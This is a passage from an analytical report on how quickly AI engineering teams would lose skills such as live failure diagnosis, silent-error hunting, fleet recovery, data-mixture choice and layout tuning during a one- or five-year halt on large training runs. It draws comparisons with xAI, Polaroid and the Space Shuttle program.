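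*Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study of interrupted work, found that how much people forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away, but not on how quickly they had learned.

None of these studies tested anything like reading a training log. Tatel's definition of a procedural skill requires a physical action, so it would exclude most of what an AI engineer does. Even emergency medicine, where forgetting can kill people, has little good evidence. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* (Oskar, Prehoda and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,349 publications and found only 37 that qualified. Few of the 37 focused mainly on forgetting, and most covered short periods.

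AI engineers would also keep some of their skills in use, since they could train small models, write code and run clusters that serve existing models. The 2025 review lists occasional practice among the factors that may slow forgetting. Refresher courses don't always work, though. Tatel cites research on tank crews in which simple exercises often failed to restore skills such as operating the gun.

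### Evidence that the skills might return quickly

OpenAI's engineers have given the best-known reason for optimism. In the recorded discussion of GPT-4.5 in April 2025, chief executive Sam Altman asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4, which hundreds of people had worked on. The engineers answered that it would probably take five to ten people. OpenAI had some evidence for this, because it had already used methods from the GPT-4.5 project to train GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's ability, with far fewer people.

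The estimate came from people in continuous practice. They had just finished a larger run, their software was current, and other staff were keeping the clusters working. Five to ten people might be enough for the run, but they would depend on many others who maintained the machines, the compilers and the data. The estimate is good evidence that software and settled routines can replace most of the people on a repeat run, but it doesn't help estimate r, the share of experience that would survive each month without large runs. A proper test would give the same engineers the same task after five years on other work.

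One engineer in the discussion said that knowing something is possible makes it much easier to do. After a halt, everyone would still know that a 100,000-GPU run can work, so a returning team would at least not waste time on that question.

How quickly new companies have started large runs also suggests that the experience is easy to acquire. Elon Musk's company xAI was announced in July 2023 and began training on 100,000 H100s in Memphis a year later. Nvidia said that the cluster took 122 days to build and that training started 19 days after the first rack arrived. According to Musk, xAI then needed another 92 days to double the cluster to 200,000 GPUs. Moonshot AI, also founded in 2023, trained Kimi K2 about two years later without any loss spikes. If new companies could do this, a company resuming large runs after a break presumably could too.

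But xAI was a new company with experienced people. Its founders had worked at organizations including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and one of them, Jimmy Ba, had co-invented the Adam optimizer. Nvidia was mass-producing the GPUs and network equipment, and Dell and Supermicro were building the servers. Moonshot could use methods and code that other companies had published while training their own large models. Both companies therefore drew on skills that others were practicing every month. After a five-year halt, a returning team would find nobody with recent experience to hire, and its suppliers might have moved on to other products.

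xAI's dates also show only when training began. A large run can start quickly and still waste more than half of its time, as Meta calculated for synchronous training on 100,000 GPUs.

Groups that stopped and then restarted had a harder time. According to the Financial Times article, an Austrian entrepreneur, Florian Kaps, bought Polaroid's last film factory when it was about to close in 2008, and kept the original equipment and a few experienced staff. The new company still needed years to make high-quality colour film again, partly because suppliers had stopped making chemicals that the old film required.

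The United States had a longer gap after the last Space Shuttle flight in 2011, relying on Russian capsules to reach the International Space Station for nearly a decade. A 2019 audit found its replacement programme about two years behind schedule. Much of the gap had nothing to do with forgetting, because NASA was paying companies to develop new spacecraft rather than reviving the old one. The Shuttle is therefore closer to the case of an AI company that has to begin again with new chips, while Polaroid is a better comparison for one that restarts an old cluster.

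### Ranking the five skills

The ranking below orders skills by how quickly an organization would lose the ability to do each task on a very large run, with 1 the fastest. Skills that need scale get little practice under a compute cap. Software can preserve a skill without practice, but software for a hardware-dependent skill may stop being useful when the hardware changes. Skills are hard to maintain or relearn when feedback is rare. The ranks are judgements rather than calculations. The five-year ranks assume that factories keep producing new chips for running existing models.

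| Skill | Need for scale | Share already in software | Dependence on particular hardware | Rarity of feedback | Rank after one year | Rank after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live diagnosis | High | Low | Medium | Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Silent-error hunting | High | Medium | Medium | High | 2 | 3 |
| Fleet recovery | High for full restarts | High | High | Low | 3 | 2 |
| Mixture choice | High only for the final test | High for the search, low for the judgement | Low | Very high | 4 | 5 |
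| Layout tuning | Low | High | Very high | Low | 5 | 4 |

The skill of diagnosing problems during a live run would probably decay first. Engineers must weigh several possible causes while the run is losing time, and software handles only the simplest responses. The work is cognitive and depends on accuracy, and the hardest cases come up irregularly. The psychological and medical studies suggest that people forget this kind of skill quickly.

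Engineers get fast but incomplete feedback during a run. A rollback can get a run past a spike, as it did for K2-Horizon's flagship, without revealing the cause. After a year away from large runs, an engineer would probably still remember the list of possible causes but be worse at judging which was most likely.

Live diagnosis could rank lower if companies already had an AI model that was good at diagnosing failures when the halt began, because the stored model would work just as well five years later. The language models that Zhao and colleagues tested missed most failures. Newer models may do better, but until someone shows that they can, live diagnosis belongs at the top.

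A team might miss other skills more than the one that fades fastest. For example, a team that returned to large runs by copying a stable recipe such as Kimi K2's might seldom need to diagnose a loss spike.

After one year without large runs, the ability to find silent errors would have decayed second most. Software already contains many of the methods, but people would lose their sense of how common each fault is and which odd readings are harmless. OpenAI's engineers estimated that about half of their worries during the GPT-4.5 run were false alarms, and someone without recent experience might investigate all of them.

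Serving existing models would keep part of this skill in use, so it ranks below live diagnosis. Engineers get little feedback even in normal times, because they can't learn from corrupted calculations they don't notice.

Fleet recovery skills would decay less in the first year. The recovery software would still match the cluster, and staff would still practice replacing faulty GPUs while serving customers, though not restarting a whole cluster.

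New chips would make fleet recovery skills decay much faster. At Nvidia's recent pace, five years would bring roughly two new generations, with different racks, networks and common faults. Meta's leading causes of interruption changed substantially between its Llama 3 cluster and the 32,000-GPU job that followed, while its engineers were practicing constantly. A team returning after five years would face a bigger change with outdated software and little recent experience, so fleet recovery moves up to second place.

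Failure recovery would also be one of the fastest skills to regain. At Meta's reported rate, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have about 80 failures a day, and engineers would know within minutes whether each recovery had worked. K2-Horizon's flagship needed only 40 rollbacks in all of pre-training, so live diagnosis would take much longer to relearn, even if both skills had declined equally.

Teams could keep choosing data mixtures for small models throughout a halt, and the draft agreement would leave most of those runs without oversight. They would need a very large run only to check a forecast at full size, which engineers hardly ever get to do even now. So engineers may have little proven skill to lose, which is why mixture choice ranks low even though its feedback is the rarest. The formulas that convert losses into benchmark scores would go out of date as people adopted new benchmarks,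 but a team could fit new ones with little compute.

Layout tuning would decay little in one year, because a saved layout would run at the same speed on the same cluster. After five years of new chips, the saved layout could be almost useless, but the search procedure would still work, and engineers could practise it with an emulator such as PrismLLM. A team can also time a training step in seconds, so feedback is quick. Layout tuning therefore moves above mixture choice in the five-year ranking but stays below the other three skills.

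### Why the length of the halt matters

After one year without large runs, most of the people who had worked on them would probably still be available, and their software would still suit their machines. The main loss would be in individual skill. Engineers would work more slowly and make more mistakes, but people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and colleagues could correct one another.

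A five-year halt would do more damage to the organization. At Benkard's rate, 61 per cent of its experience would remain after one year but only 8 per cent after five. Many of the original engineers would have left, and those hired since would never have seen a large run. A new engineer can read in the code that the program rolls back after ten high losses, but may not know why the team chose ten or when the rule fails. The best time to record such reasons would be at the start of a halt, while the people who made the decisions could still explain them.

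If factories stopped making AI chips as well, the ranking after five years would probably be the same as after one. The old recovery software and layouts would still suit the surviving clusters, so fleet recovery and layout tuning would no longer be at an extra disadvantage. Live diagnosis and silent-error hunting would still decline from lack of practice. Silent errors might become more common as the chips aged.
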